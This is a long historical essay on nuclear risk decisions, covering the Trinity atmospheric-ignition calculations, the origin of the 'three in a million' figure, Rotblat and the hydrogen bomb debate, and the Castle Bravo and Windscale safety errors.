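A bomb would therefore have to split every nucleus in 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all of the energy into heating the air. Splitting a kilogram completely releases about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, roughly the size of the Trinity explosion. The bomb would have to be about 1.5 million times as powerful as Trinity, or 600 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded. In practice it would have to be larger still, because most of the energy in a fission bomb turns into radiation.

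Teller's hydrogen bomb worried the physicists more than the fission bomb did. Deuterium nuclei carry little charge and do not make electrons radiate efficiently, so less of the energy would be lost inside the bomb. For a weapon large enough to pose a danger, the physicists relied on the inverse Compton effect, which Bethe had already raised at Berkeley as an objection to Teller's scheme for burning deuterium. In a large hot region, X-rays hit hot electrons on the way out and take energy from them, which strengthens the radiation and cools the air further. The physicists calculated that this would stop a spreading reaction within a tiny fraction of the atmosphere's depth.

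The summary at the front of the report, as quoted by Yiu, concludes that this extra cooling "will make a chain reaction in air impossible" even for bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres. This conflicts with Wiescher and Langanke's reading of the sentence before it, which they take to mean that much larger bombs might still be dangerous.

The final page is more guarded. The three physicists wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. But they left open a distant chance that air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".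 By contrast, the project's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had assured that the air could not be ignited.

### Where "three in a million" came from

LA-602 gives a safety factor that compares two rates of energy, not the probability of destroying the world. Converting that factor into a probability would require estimating how likely the physicists were to be wrong about the cross-section or the energy losses. Yet many accounts say that the physicists put the chance at slightly less than three in a million.

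The figure of three in one million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 article "The bomb – the end of the world?" in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. She reported a conversation in which Compton told her about Oppenheimer's visit. According to Buck, Compton said he would not have gone on with the project if calculation had shown the chance of igniting the atmosphere to be more than about three in one million, and it turned out to be slightly lower. The figure was therefore the limit of what he would accept, and Buck did not explain how anyone had calculated the chance itself.

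Later versions changed the figure from three in a million. Horgan gives it as one in three million in both of his articles, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that lowers the expected loss from nearly 7,000 lives to fewer than 800. He also writes that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds. But Compton ran the Chicago laboratory, and Los Alamos answered to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project.

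There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. She had no scientific training and was writing fourteen years after the test. *Nautilus* found that many of the remarks she attributed to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. He said Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's, which would explain why Compton still worried about the danger when others had stopped. No calculation from the time that gives this number has come to light.

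Buck also reports Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If he said this in 1942, he believed that some risks were too great to take even in a race with Hitler. The remark is weak evidence, since he would have been describing his own conduct long afterwards, when he knew that the bomb had worked and the world had survived.

Bethe objected to giving any probability at all. In 1976 he wrote that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right that ignition did not depend on chance. Nitrogen either can burn under these conditions or it cannot, so a second test would not have added a new risk. But in 1945 people could still be uncertain which was true, because they had to decide using a calculation that might contain a mistake. By his own account, Bethe first found ignition "incredibly unlikely"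 and called it impossible only after Konopinski had done more work.

### Bridgman's objection

The most thoughtful objection came in 1946 from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures. The United States was preparing to test atomic bombs in the Pacific, at least one of them under water, and Bridgman wrote to ask Bethe whether such an explosion could start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far beyond experience, and that the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

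Bridgman feared that the public would discover that scientists had risked everyone's lives on flimsy evidence, and that the reaction would end scientific freedom. He did not really expect the sea to burn, and he was partly defending his own profession. Still, his point about evidence holds even if the danger is imaginary. People who cannot check a calculation have to trust those who made it, so they can reasonably ask how carefully it was done and who reviewed it.

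Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded Bridgman's views to Groves on 13 March 1946. Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Bethe on whether air or water could explode. The underwater test went ahead that July, and LA-602 followed in August. Bridgman's letter may have prompted LA-602, but no document connects them, and nothing shows that he changed the test plans.

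### Later checks

Weapons scientists went back to the question several times. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked Gregory Breit, who had arranged for American physics journals to withhold sensitive papers in 1940, to repeat the calculation from first principles. Breit's group improved some of the methods and reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein thinks Teller felt it was worth checking again but did not expect trouble.

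In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to make the missing measurement. Physicists there fired nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen, and oxygen at oxygen, and recorded how often they fused. Alexander Zucker, one of the young experimenters, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why anyone wanted the data. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the real safety margin was wider. Zucker and his colleagues published their results in 1953, after the United States had exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952.

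Wiescher and Langanke probably overstate the case when they write that fear of a chain reaction in the air persisted throughout the testing programme. Teller and the Oak Ridge laboratory did check that the air would not ignite, but this does not show that they doubted it, and they were also interested in fusion as a way of making weapons. The difficulty of building a hydrogen bomb was reassuring, because its designers had to work hard to make even deuterium burn, and nitrogen is much harder to ignite.

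The dispute became public again in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the oceans and melt the planet. He cited Buck's figure. Bethe's reply in 1976 included the sentence about probabilities quoted above. He agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones. Dudley conceded some points but proposed that ordinary hydrogen in seawater might burn instead. The magazine's editor closed the correspondence and explained that ordinary hydrogen fuses only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

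Readers may not have been able to check LA-602 at the time. Wiescher and Langanke say the government declassified it in 1979, although Nautilus gives 1973.

Roger Batzel, who directed the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote to the Department of Energy that a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea was "completely impossible". According to Yiu, Batzel also wrote that even an ocean of pure deuterium would not burn, because the pressure would be too low.

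Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the same laboratory, published a fuller analysis in 1979 of the conditions under which a nuclear reaction could spread through a planet's air or oceans. Their calculations ruled out ignition of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans under any circumstances. But they found that an ocean could burn if it had about twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's, which has roughly one deuterium atom for every 6,000 hydrogen atoms. Igniting it would also take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the size of the largest ever tested. This result does not fit well with the claim about pure deuterium, unless Batzel was thinking only of bombs that people might conceivably build.

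### Who was told?

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the physicists were more worried than they later admitted. He also found no evidence that they had told the civilian leaders of the United States about the risk. Wellerstein does not fully accept the first claim, but he thinks Ellsberg showed that the danger was harder to dismiss in 1945 than Bethe suggested.

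The claim about civilian leaders is an argument from silence, and two pieces of evidence count against its broadest form. Serber recalled that Compton talked about the problem and that it got into a document sent to Washington, where someone occasionally noticed it and sent the question back to the scientists. But Serber wrote this about fifty years later and did not say who had read the document. Conant, a senior civilian, had certainly heard of the idea by the morning of the test, if only as a joke. Neither man's account shows that anyone explained it to Roosevelt, Truman or Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so Ellsberg may well be right about them.

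It is harder to tell whether anyone raised the question with Groves before the test. In the film *Oppenheimer* (2023), he asks Oppenheimer whether pushing the button might destroy the world. Spivey writes that a version of this conversation really happened, but the exchange she goes on to describe is between Teller and Bethe at Berkeley, so it isn't evidence about Groves. The first clear sign that anyone raised the question with him is the message about Bridgman in March 1946, eight months after the test.

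Adolf Hitler did hear of such a danger, according to his armaments minister, Albert Speer. In his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*, Speer recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could control nuclear fission with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star, and that he sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

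Speer served twenty years in prison for his part in the war and published this about twenty-five years after it ended, in a memoir in which he tried to explain himself. He also described a different fear. He asked whether fission would run out of control, and did not mention nitrogen in the air. He did not claim that Hitler gave up the bomb for this reason, although people sometimes tell the story that way. The German project faltered mainly because its scientists doubted that they could finish a weapon in time to affect the war. The popular contrast, in which Hitler heard about the danger and American leaders did not, therefore depends on one man's late memoir and a gap in the American records.

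## Did the bomb builders stop when their rival was gone?

American work on the atomic bomb began because physicists feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 the project's leaders had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The Trinity test went ahead about ten weeks later. In 1949 the Soviet Union became a new rival when it tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman had to decide whether to respond by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In both 1945 and 1949, the catastrophe people feared was nuclear war, which could destroy cities in several countries or, with hydrogen bombs, endanger humanity as a whole.

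### What the Americans knew about Germany

Fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942, when Arthur Compton warned that the Germans might be dropping fission bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed they knew what the Americans knew. At about the same time, the Germans decided against a large effort to build a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress. General Leslie Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat this as final while any evidence left room for doubt. By June, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense.

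Firmer evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, examined documents in Strasbourg after the city fell in November 1944. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later description of them as "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. At the time he was less certain and wanted confirmation. Groves was not convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had captured the remaining German scientists and material.

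Most of the scientists building the bomb learned late what the Alsos mission had found about the German project. The historian Martin Sherwin says in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989) that Los Alamos did not hear about the findings until much later. At the project's Chicago laboratory, Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote in *The Franck Report* (1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress "to the last day of the European war". Scientists who kept working through the winter of 1944 may therefore have believed that they were still in a race. What they did in the ten weeks between Germany's surrender and the Trinity test is better evidence of their motives.

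### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had begun working on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939, after deciding that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. At Los Alamos he saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, and began to doubt that Germany could match this during the war. Then James Chadwick, who led the British team, gave him early word of intelligence reports that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

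Rotblat insisted in 1989 that this conversation took place in October 1944, before Alsos reached Strasbourg. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* dates it to November. October is plausible, because the British had reached their conclusion about a year earlier. The department calls him the only wartime scientist at Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons.

Rotblat also remembered a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. If Rotblat remembered correctly, the head of the project already had another rival in mind. But in one interview Rotblat quoted Groves as calling this the "whole purpose" of the project, and in another only "one purpose", and he admitted that he did not have the exact words. According to a short tribute in The New York Review of Books in 2005, which drew on Rotblat's emails, the remark shocked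 him, but he left because of the news about Germany.

Rotblat's departure could hardly have persuaded anyone else to leave, because security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. The officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and they imposed the ban even though they conceded that the file was worthless. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

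### Why the others stayed

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat lists the reasons other scientists gave him for continuing to work on the bomb. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group thought the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these three groups together were a minority and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

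He gathered these reasons from conversations, some many years later, and he had made the opposite choice himself, so the list is a poor guide to how many people held each view. But Hans Bethe, who had stayed, said something similar in 1954. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript of a government hearing, heads Bethe's testimony with his statement that "Only ... when the bomb dropped on Japan" did he and his colleagues start thinking about the moral implications.

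Even the scientists who protested in 1945 did not ask for the work to stop. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Chicago group formed after Compton brought back this news. Its members proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. They thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. If international control was impossible, they thought it better to delay revealing the bomb until the United States had built up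 a stockpile.

Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack during the war. Yet they asked Truman only to publish his surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before he decided whether to use the bomb. An earlier draft had asked him not to use it in that phase of the war. The notes to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* report that 59 people signed that version and that Szilard softened it to win more support. The final petition is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. According to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

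The war with Japan is the explanation for finishing the bomb that has the best evidence from the time. Japan was still fighting, though it was not competing to build a bomb, and even Szilard's petition accepted that atomic attacks might be "an effective method of warfare". Curiosity fits what Rotblat heard and explains why many scientists wanted at least to see the test, but not why officials wanted a weapon. The evidence about cost is thinner. Franck and his colleagues expected people to argue that Congress and the public would demand a return on so much money, and they answered that the United States had made large stocks of poison gas without using them. This shows that people were considering the argument, but not that it was decisive.

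The project's momentum is hard to separate from the other reasons it continued. By May 1945 the bomb was nearly ready, and the protesters assumed it would be finished and argued about what to do with it. The German threat had been enough to start the project, but the work no longer depended on that threat by the time it ended.

### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the Super. He wanted to commit talent and money comparable to what had gone into the first atomic weapons, so that the United States would "stay ahead".

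The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the same thing, with help from Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Supporters of the Super argued that the Soviets would sooner or later succeed in making one, and that giving it up would mean second-class status at best and surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Teller had wanted to build it since 1942, but the Soviet test gave him a much more receptive audience.

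The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee's report of 30 October 1949 records that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked, but gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing a working bomb within five years. The report gives no other odds, and nobody estimated the chance that building the bomb would end in disaster.

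Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority statement. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The second range is smaller because a blast spreads in three dimensions. Its radius grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the square of the radius:

area ratio = (energy ratio)<sup>2/3</sup>

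100<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 22 and 1,000<sup>2/3</sup> = 100

The committee could not say whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Its special advantage was that it could devastate a huge area at once. The majority thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and wrote that it should never be produced. They did not think American work on it would deter the Soviets, and they thought the existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviets used a Super.

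In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect the test that any advanced programme would need.

The committee was still willing to compete with the Soviet Union but wanted to rule out one kind of weapon. The same report called for more fissile material, more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and work on "boosters", fission bombs improved by a small amount of fusion.

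### Truman's seven minutes

The commissioners split three to two against an immediate programme and told Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally settle the question themselves. He appointed three advisers: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the Super. A 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books describes what followed. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. The military chiefs argued in a paper to Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. By 19 January Truman had told his staff that their argument made good sense.

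On 31 January 1950 the three advisers brought Truman their recommendation to go ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." The wording comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, and the chiefs' paper supports it. The evidence that competition with the Soviet Union changed this decision is about as clear as any record could provide. The Super was a theoretical study before the Soviet test, and six months after the test Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

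Secrecy also narrowed Truman's choices. George Kennan, who was advising Acheson on policy, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman wanted to act before newspaper stories forced him to, and there was almost no public debate. No one brought him a detailed version of the Fermi and Rabi proposal.

### "Technically sweet"

Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. The 1949 design still relied on Teller's wartime idea of igniting deuterium with a fission bomb. But deuterium, like air, tended to lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. Sherwin recalled a member of the advisory committee saying that the design looked "worse and worse" with each of Teller's progress reports.

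Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design for the hydrogen bomb, in which X-rays from a fission bomb would first compress separate fusion fuel inside a heavy casing. Nuclei collide more often in dense fuel, and more of the energy stays in the fuel long enough to keep it burning. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition to developing the bomb.

At a 1954 hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb. He also doubted that his committee would have written its 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb in the same tone if it had known about the later design.

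Oppenheimer made the remark while defending his loyalty, when a change of mind about engineering sounded safer than moral opposition to a weapon the president had ordered. People often quote it as a confession that scientists cannot resist an elegant idea, and it does match the curiosity that Rotblat described. But the statement Oppenheimer signed in 1949 rested mainly on moral and political grounds. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first denied that his opposition had been unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the statement opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort. The remark cannot explain Truman's decision, which came a year before the "sweet" design existed.

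### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

American actions had sped up Soviet work before. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on it in early 1945. In May the project's leaders asked for only a modest expansion. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 it employed over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. This is close to what Franck and his colleagues had predicted, although Soviet spies were already reporting on the American bomb and the project would have grown anyway.

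By 1949 the Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb, without waiting for an American decision. In June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm had begun leading a group in Moscow to design one, and Andrei Sakharov was a member. No evidence has emerged that Stalin's government hesitated. In his memoirs Sakharov denied that Fermi and Rabi's proposal could have worked, and thought Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed judgement, not direct evidence of what Stalin would have done. Still, it makes the majority's hope of leading by example look unrealistic.

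Whether the United States could safely have waited is a separate question. Strauss believed the decision came just in time, since the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, followed the first American one by less than a year. But the Soviet device was closer to a large boosted fission bomb, and the Soviets did not test a bomb of the compressed design until November 1955, three years after the Americans. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American weapons, calculated that if the United States had begun its programme only after the 1953 Soviet test, and had moved no faster than it actually did, it would have tested its bomb in April 1956. He thought the test would have come even sooner, because theoretical work would have continued in the meantime. A lag of a few months behind the Soviet Union would have mattered little, because the United States had far more atomic bombs.

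The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical case but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. It argues that Truman was right on the choice put before him, and that the missed opportunity was a ban on large thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have let both sides continue their calculations and would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, since American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside the country. Stalin might well have refused, but neither government ever raised the possibility with the other.

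## What happened when nuclear teams under deadline got the science wrong?

The physicists who calculated that a bomb would not ignite the air were right, but nuclear scientists working to government timetables in the 1950s twice misjudged safety. On 1 March 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy and dropped radioactive debris on inhabited Pacific islands. In October 1957, a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire while making material for British nuclear weapons. The harm was regional in both cases, and the surviving records show fairly well what the experts misunderstood and what part haste played.

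### The lithium error

An earlier American hydrogen device, Mike, had exploded in November 1952 with a force of 10.4 megatons (a megaton is a million tons of TNT). But it weighed 80,000 pounds, needed refrigeration and filled a three-storey building, so nobody could use it as a weapon. Bravo tested lithium deuteride, a solid fuel that combines lithium with deuterium and needs no refrigeration.

The lithium supplies tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses with deuterium very readily. A neutron that hits a nucleus of lithium-6 splits it:

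lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium-4

Only 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the designers thought the lithium-7 would be inert. The usual explanation is that they expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes most of a second to decay. A bomb's fuel burns in millionths of a second, so the lithium-8 would have decayed too late to affect the explosion.

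They had overlooked what a fast neutron can do:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium-4 + slower neutron

Producing tritium from lithium-7 absorbs about 2.5 MeV, so a slow neutron cannot cause the reaction. But deuterium-tritium fusion releases neutrons of about 14 MeV. The lithium-7 therefore produced extra tritium, which led to more fusion and more fast neutrons. The bomb released 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings gives it as 5 to 6.

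The physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere had also lacked a key measurement, but they had assumed the worst case. Bravo's designers in effect assumed that the dangerous reaction in lithium-7 never happened. Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

The test's planners allowed for a larger yield than the designers predicted. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history based on the records of the military task force that ran the test, reports that the task force's scientists had asked Los Alamos for the largest yield Bravo could produce. The answer, sent on 18 February, allowed for about 15 megatons. The planners used that maximum to decide how to protect people, and the most likely yield to decide how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already set the distances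 for aircraft using an even higher figure. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself, which suggests that a generous upper bound can protect people even when nobody knows what might cause the worst case.

### Why fallout reached the islands

Brookings attributes the contamination to the mistaken yield. Kunkle and Ristvet argue instead that fallout would have reached the same islands if Bravo had exploded with the predicted yield. Their best evidence is a 7-megaton test in April 1954, which sent up a cloud 94,000 feet high and 45 miles wide within ten minutes. In the same time, Bravo's cloud rose above 115,000 feet and grew to 75 miles wide. Every bomb exploded at Bikini in that series left measurable contamination on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 100 miles to the east. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so they had a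 stake in the question, but the comparison with the April test supports their argument.

The more serious mistake was about where the debris would go. After Mike, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of it. They inferred that most had entered the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of air that begins at about 60,000 feet there, and had stayed up long enough to become harmless. For Bravo, they calculated the fallout as if it would come from a column 15 miles wide reaching up to the stratosphere. They did not count on the stratosphere to hold the rest, but particles falling from it at the standard rate of 5,000 feet an hour would take a long time to land:

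60,000 ÷ 5,000 = 12 hours

By then the debris should have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity. To add a safety margin, the planners also counted fallout over 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles, and widened the area they treated as dangerous.

The margins were too small because the forecasters had misjudged the cloud. The Bravo explosion threw about ten million tons of pulverised coral from the reef into the air. Some grains that reached Rongelap were half a millimetre across, and they fell much faster than the forecasters had assumed. They came from a cloud about 100 miles wide at the base of the stratosphere. Wind measurements just before the test put the centre line of the fallout 45 miles from Rongelap. A column 15 miles wide would have easily missed the atoll, but the cloud extended about 50 miles to either side of its centre, far enough to reach it. Potentially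 lethal fallout began landing on Rongelap's uninhabited northern islands within five hours.

One scientist, Harold Plank, had seen a hint of this. He directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, and in July 1953 he reported that some debris might have fallen from its top. The planners treated this as an academic question. Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, was telling them the opposite. He was so confident that the stratosphere would trap the debris that he wanted to relax the rule about wind direction. The planners kept the rule, so they were not simply choosing the most convenient advice.

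They had also considered unfamiliar dangers. Before the Mike test, oceanographers warned that an underwater landslide could cause a destructive tsunami, a risk that "can by no means be ruled out". Participants at a Chicago meeting in September 1952 decided that the chance was too small to justify major changes, but recommended precautions and warnings. Two other researchers studied whether dust from the explosion might cool the whole Earth and found no appreciable chance of it. Neither disaster happened. The harm came from fallout, which everyone knew about and thought they had calculated conservatively.

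### The order to fire

Five days before the test, forecasters expected the fallout to spread between north-west and north-east, away from the inhabited islands, according to *BRAVO Test*, a chapter of the official history. By midnight before the test, the low-altitude winds had become light and variable. *The Bravo Accident* records that the task force downgraded Bikini's outlook to "unfavorable" and ordered its ships 50 miles further out to sea. On the most pessimistic forecast, some winds would blow towards Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik, where American servicemen ran a weather station. The forecasters thought debris would take 12 to 15 hours to get there and would be safe by then. General Percy Clarkson, the commander, confirmed the order to fire at 6.45 a.m.

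Critics have treated the decision to fire as reckless because the wind was blowing towards people. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that debris in those low-altitude winds would have sunk within an hour or two into the trade winds, which would have carried it back to Bikini. This is a good answer about the winds, since the dangerous fallout came from much higher up. But Clarkson's orders were to fire only if populated islands faced no health hazard, and his confidence depended heavily on one earlier explosion of similar size, even though nobody had found most of its debris.

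The fallout covered about 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos. According to a summary circulated by CPEO (2014), an environmental organisation, 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen were evacuated. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of islanders overexposed at about 665, which is higher presumably because the task force did not move everyone the fallout reached. People on Utirik, another atoll in the fallout's path, were still waiting to leave on 3 March. Fallout also hit 23 fishermen on a Japanese boat, the Lucky Dragon, and this made the accident known to the world. Nielsen writes that the fallout caused many deaths, but that the number is disputed. Rongelap's people returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining radiation, according to the Nuclear Museum.

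On 31 March Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had not followed the predictions. The task force protested privately that the forecast had been essentially correct. The winds that mattered had differed from it by about ten degrees, a normal error. Strauss may have been relying on poor early information about the fallout, but his explanation blamed the weather for a scientific mistake.

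### What the Soviet test changed

The device the Soviet Union had tested in August 1953 yielded about half a megaton, much less than Mike, but its designers could turn it into a bomb for an aircraft. The United States responded with an Emergency Capability Program, which had presidential authority to produce a deliverable weapon as early as possible. The programme redirected the Castle tests, which were already being planned, towards finding a design that factories could rush into production. Kunkle and Ristvet write that some scientists, senators and generals thought the future of the free world might depend on Bravo. Competition with the Soviet Union affected the purpose and pace of the test.

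The evidence that the race reduced safety work is weaker. The obvious precaution was to evacuate the nearby atolls before a test. The Americans had moved Rongelap's people during the 1946 tests and evacuated another atoll, Ujelang, for Mike. For Castle, they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuations. The recorded reasons were Mike's apparently harmless fallout and cuts in military budgets, not the Soviet threat. No document that Kunkle and Ristvet quote shows that the race decided the matter, though a planner in a hurry might have welcomed both reasons.

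Bravo was ready by 27 February, but Clarkson had orders not to fire before 1 March, so the team missed somewhat better winds on 27 or 28 February. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, later complained that it would be better to prepare a bomb early and fire when the weather was suitable. The better winds would probably not have made up for such a badly mistaken picture of the cloud.

Detonating the bomb on a reef also increased the fallout. Dropping it from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, and detonating it on a barge in deep water would have thrown up less coral. But the scientists wanted elaborate measurements, which required a fixed position on land, and they doubted that even the largest bomber could safely take off with the device. Scientists in any hydrogen bomb programme would have wanted those measurements, but those in a less urgent one might have studied lithium-7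 more thoroughly before a full-scale explosion.

The same scientists were willing to cancel a test that no longer served a purpose. After Bravo made another Los Alamos design obsolete, Graves and Ogle cancelled that design's test, although the device was already assembled at the site and might have produced the largest American explosion ever. Competition therefore explains much of why Bravo happened in early 1954, but most of what went wrong happened because the scientists misunderstood lithium and fallout.

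### Energy stored in graphite

Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. They used graphite as a moderator and air blown through the core as a coolant. Fast neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of their places in the crystal. Ragheb (2017), in *Windscale Accident*, describes the damage as vacancies, where atoms are missing, and interstitials, where displaced atoms sit between the others. The displaced atoms hold extra energy, as a bent spring does. Physicists call it Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who predicted the effect.

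If the graphite stays fairly cool, most of the atoms cannot move back, and the energy accumulates. Heating frees some of them, and as they return to their places they give off heat that frees others. A sudden release could make the core dangerously hot. After one unplanned release, the operators began releasing the energy deliberately. They shut down the pile, turned off the fans, and restarted it at low power to warm the graphite until the stored energy began to heat it further.

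Releasing the pile's Wigner energy was difficult. According to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers had built the pile before they understood this energy, and it had too few instruments to show what was happening inside. The October 1957 release was the eighth, and the man in charge had no formal written instructions except a memo of fewer than a hundred words. Continuing with a procedure known to be unreliable resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated warning signs.

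Pressure to produce more had affected the pile from the beginning. In 1950 its managers decided to trim the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges, because the metal absorbed neutrons and so reduced output. The fins carried heat from the fuel into the air, so trimming them also reduced cooling. Lowry (2017), drawing on the official historian Lorna Arnold, reports that the timetable was too tight to send the cartridges back to the factory, so staff trimmed the fins at Windscale.

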